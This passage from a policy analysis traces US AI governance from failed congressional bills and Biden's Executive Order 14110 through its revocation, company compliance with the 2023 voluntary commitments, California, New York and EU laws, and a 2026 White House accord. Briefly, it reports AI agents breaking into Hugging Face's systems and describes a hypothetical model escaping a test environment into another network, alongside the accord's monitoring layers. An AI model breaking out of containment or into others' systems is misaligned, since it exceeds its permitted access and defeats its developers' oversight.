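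The calendar lists bills that the full Senate may take up. The last three therefore needed a Senate vote, a House vote and the president's signature before Congress ended on January 3, 2025, about two weeks later. None received a Senate vote. Three bipartisan bills on AI in elections, which the Senate Rules Committee had approved in May, also did not pass.

Congress did pass some AI provisions on December 18, in the annual defense bill. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) describes them as the first, and probably the only, ones this Congress passed. They directed defense agencies to start pilot programs and adopt more AI, and did little to regulate its use.

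### Explanations for the lack of a statute

In December 2024, Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the November election, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). His account is plausible, because Republicans had just won the Senate and could expect more control over any bill in January. But Schumer was not a neutral witness, since he was still majority leader and had the most say over what the Senate voted on. Axios (2024) had reported in November that Democrats' main priority was confirming Biden's judges, and that the defense bill was the only realistic way to pass AI measures.

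Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had briefed the working group, told Roll Call in May that specific legislation was unlikely in an election year when voters cared most about inflation and the economy.

Dividing the work among committees left even less time for legislation. The working group acknowledged that AI does not fit neatly within one committee's jurisdiction. The group's own process took up most of the period from June 2023 to May 2024, although committees could work on bills at the same time and some did. The Thune-Klobuchar bill then took nearly five months to get from committee approval to the Senate calendar.

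Disagreement over substance also mattered. Microsoft supported licensing, while IBM preferred rules for specific risky uses, and Krishna opposed licensing at the first forum. Jalonick and O'Brien found that some members of Congress worried more about overregulation and others more about AI's risks, often along party lines. Young said in November 2023 that he was surprised by how little participants had disagreed about government's role. But agreeing that government should have a role is much easier than agreeing on who must test a model and what happens if it fails.

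Many senators feared that a hasty law would slow innovation. Rounds and other Republicans said after the first forum that Congress was not ready to legislate. Young said he had joined the process partly to stop Congress from acting more broadly than necessary. Schumer shared some of this caution, saying that the European Union "went too fast" with its AI Act and then had to revise its draft.

The evidence on lobbying is weaker. The nonprofit OpenSecrets counted 460 organizations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 in 2022, according to Roll Call. They ranged from AARP, which represents older Americans, to the property company Zillow, so the increase does not show that most opposed regulation. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who took part in the forums, said industry groups had pushed hard for innovation over protections. The roadmap's emphasis is consistent with her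 account but does not show that lobbying stopped any particular bill.

Disagreement over substance probably best explains why licensing made so little progress. It explains the failure of the Thune-Klobuchar bill less well, since four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored it. The late committee work and the election seem more important for that bill.

### Whether the pledges eased the pressure for a law

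The commitments might have contributed to the delay. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) describes a pattern from earlier fights over social media: lawmakers debate a bill, companies promise to deal with the problem themselves, and the bill dies. Klobuchar had seen something similar when she fought for the Honest Ads Act, which would have applied the disclaimer rules for television and print political ads to online ones. Platforms then introduced their own transparency measures, and the act never passed.

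In July 2023, though, Klobuchar, Blumenthal and Ed Markey of Massachusetts all said that Congress still had to act, as did EPIC (2023). Schumer later held nine forums. When the working group explained in 2024 why it was leaving so much to committees, it did not argue that companies had the risks under control. If the pledges had persuaded the group's four senators that a law was less urgent, the roadmap would have been an obvious place to say so.

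There is better evidence of this effect from 2026. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that on September 29, the day Trump and six AI companies signed a new voluntary commitment, Johnson declined to promise legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal controls. But he had said two weeks earlier that companies could "self-police," so he was using the new pledge to defend a position he already held. Some opponents of regulation may have used the 2023 commitments in the same way, but the commitments were probably not a main reason the bills of 2023 and 2024 failed.

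### Congress in 2026

Also on September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges," and that any federal standard must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He added that he was working with Thune, now majority leader, and Klobuchar on a separate bill about catastrophic risk.

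At that point Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to test their most powerful models. The only enacted measure in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (last updated December 2025) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) lists several bipartisan safety bills, none with enough support to advance. One, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks but would override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among Democrats. Another, from Hawley and Blumenthal, would create an Energy Department program to test advanced models. Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill,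 wanted Congress to take up the issue between the November midterms and the arrival of new members in January.

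## The executive order, its revocation and what became of the commitments

### What the order required of companies

The last claim in the stopgap description is that the commitments stood in for binding rules until those rules arrived. Biden issued a candidate for those rules, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023, seven weeks after the second group of companies signed. The White House described the order as building on the work that had led to the commitments.

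Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies. Its main demand on private companies is in section 4.2, where Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models." These are broad, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the government:

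- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected them
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

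This threshold was much easier to apply than the phrase "overall more powerful" in the commitments, because a company can count operations before it starts training. But it was about five times the computation used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could therefore have used twice GPT-4's computation to train a more powerful model without having to report it to the government.

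Biden's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defense. The act also lets the government demand information from companies about industrial capacity. Some Republicans and business groups objected that Biden was stretching an emergency law to cover commercial software. Even on his reading, section 4.2 gave the government only a right to information, so a company that reported alarming test results could still release the model.

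### How the order used the earlier documents

The order also gave the Blueprint and the risk framework force they lacked on their own, though only inside the government. Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and named both documents as sources. OMB issued the practices in March 2024 and gave agencies until December 1 to comply or stop using any noncompliant system, unless they obtained an extension or waiver.

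If a federal agency had used the résumé-screening tool that marked down women, OMB's rules would have required it to test the tool for such disparities, notify the applicants it harmed, and give them a way to reach a person where practicable. The order would not have imposed any of these duties on a private employer using the same software.

Biden also directed NIST to write guidance on red-teaming and a generative AI companion to the risk framework. By July 2024, according to the White House, NIST had finished the companion, and its new AI Safety Institute had issued guidelines on preventing the misuse of advanced models. All of this guidance was voluntary for companies.

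### Which commitments became duties

The order turned parts of three of the eight commitments into reporting duties for companies above the computing threshold, but it made none of the eight fully mandatory.

| Commitment | Effect of the order on companies | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Report results to the government | Using outside testers, and acting on the results |
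| 2. Sharing information on risks | Report to the government | Sharing with other companies |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Report who holds them and how the company protects them | The level of protection |
| 4. Rewards for finding weaknesses | None | Everything |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | None; Commerce studied methods and agencies received guidance on their own content | Everything |
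| 6. Public reports | None; reports under the order went to officials | Everything |
| 7. Research on risks to society | None; agencies received instructions on privacy and discrimination | Everything |
| 8. AI for problems such as cancer | None; agencies supported research | Everything |

The Commerce Department proposed a detailed regulation in September 2024 that would have required companies to report every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

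The order almost certainly did not trigger the expiry clause, under which the commitments last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. An instruction to agencies is not a regulation in the ordinary sense. The Commerce proposal would have been one, but it never took effect, and it dealt with only parts of three of the eight commitments.

On July 26, 2024, nearly nine months after the order, the White House announced that Apple had become the sixteenth signatory, so it evidently thought the commitments were still in effect. It published the news alongside a progress report on the order, and seems to have regarded the order and the commitments as working together.

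### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. He did not need Congress or the companies to agree. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy. OMB replaced its rules for agencies that April, keeping requirements for testing and appeals in "high-impact" uses. Commerce did not finalize the reporting rule.

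The commitments were harder for Trump to cancel than the order because the companies, not the government, had made them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody undid them when Trump revoked the order. The order, which had legal force and was supposed to strengthen the commitments, had lasted less than fifteen months.

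In March 2025 Anthropic removed material about the commitments from its website. After TechCrunch reported the removal, the company said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check so far. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

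The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not fit its company scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat program.

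A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, which is different from finding that the company broke it. A company that keeps its weights on isolated machines, restricts access to a dozen employees and publishes nothing about these measures would score zero on weight security, while a company with weaker protection and an informative web page could score two out of three. Only the sixth commitment, on public reports, obliged companies to publish such evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

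A zero is more damaging for other commitments, such as rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, where eight companies scored zero and the average score was 34%. A bounty program cannot work if outsiders don't know about it, so a company that runs one has every reason to publicize it.

High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without models that generate audio or images received full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

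Only OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the best overall scores, had red-teamed for every category of risk that the commitments list. They were also the only companies with a clear arrangement for sharing nonpublic information with the government, through agreements with the AI Safety Institute. In both areas, they were voluntarily doing some of what Biden's order had tried to require.

The study cannot show how much of this the commitments caused. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments' text. They recommend that companies making future pledges publish a report after six months on what they changed.

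### Models released without safety reports

Disputes arose in 2025 over the sixth commitment, to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, calling it experimental, and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI, which had never signed the 2023 commitments, released Grok 4 without a report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI published a report in August.

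Google's case looks like a permitted delay, since the sixth commitment sets no deadline. But publishing the results after people have started using a model defeats much of the purpose.

OpenAI's obligation to publish a report on GPT-4.1 depended on how the ambiguous July scope rule was read. The model was better than GPT-4 but weaker overall than the best models of April 2025, so the rule covered it only if the benchmark remained at its 2023 level. No one had the authority to decide which benchmark applied, and OpenAI's own view prevailed.

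### Laws in California, New York and Europe

By then, legislators elsewhere were writing rules that left companies less room for interpretation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in Biden's executive order, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

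Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI are already citing the act to argue that the autonomy of the company's AI agents is no defense, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The suit concerns an incident in which the agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

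The European Union's AI Act goes further, and since August 2, 2025, it has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also has rules on marking AI-generated content.

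Together, the California and EU laws deal with testing, incident reports, weight security, public documentation and the marking of content, which correspond roughly to five of the eight commitments. Neither requires companies to offer bounties for weaknesses or work on cancer and climate change, and they overlap only slightly with the seventh commitment, on research into risks to society. A company could still argue that these laws have ended the commitments, because the expiry clause is not limited to federal rules. But the White House had a law from Congress in mind when it announced the commitments.

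The claim that the commitments were a placeholder for binding rules is therefore partly true. Binding rules on several of the same subjects followed two to three years later, and some closely resemble the commitments, though this does not prove that legislators copied them. In Washington, the commitments were supposed to lead to firmer measures, but the only binding one was revoked, and the next administration returned to pledges.

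### The 2026 Joint Commitment

Trump approached that return in stages. In May 2026 officials called off a signing ceremony after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected even to voluntary government review of frontier models. In June Trump signed an order on voluntary review, for up to 30 days before release. *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), an unsigned blog post, describes the order as focused on cybersecurity and national security, with secret benchmarks from the National Security Agency. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but kept the rulebook private.

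On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the six, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed the 2023 commitments, but xAI, now part of SpaceX, had not. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the commitments in July 2023, attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had proposed the accord and circulated the draft.

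The signatories agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to stop models from hacking into systems.
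2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

If a model breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's network, the developer's controls should detect the breach, and its internal team should establish why the controls failed to prevent it. The auditor should then judge whether the fix works, and the board committee should ensure that management has made it. The 2023 commitments contained no comparable chain of responsibility within the developer.

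| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Sixteen companies over a year | Six companies |
| Scope | New generative models above a threshold of overall power; subjects include bias, privacy and watermarks | Frontier models in training and use; mainly dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
| Outside checking | Independent experts help test models; nobody audits the company's compliance | An external auditor assesses the company's controls and reports to its board |
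| Publication | Reports on significant new models | Not among the four layers |
| Expiry | When regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | No stated end; a law "may make sense" over time |

The external audit is the clearest improvement on 2023, when critics' main complaint was that no one checked compliance. But the company chooses the auditor, and the findings go to its own board. An outsider trying to repeat the study by Wang and colleagues might have less information, because the four layers do not include public reports.

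Trump called the accord "morally binding," and there is no penalty for breaking it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing." They also note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

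Duball calls the accord "a stopgap to federal legislation," as reporters called the 2023 commitments. The description fits the new accord less well. Biden had asked for a law, and the companies had tied their 2023 pledges to its passage. Trump opposes new AI rules, and the signatories of the new accord wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The accord originally had no timetable either. On December 3 the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have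 their board committees review compliance by the same day. They have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.
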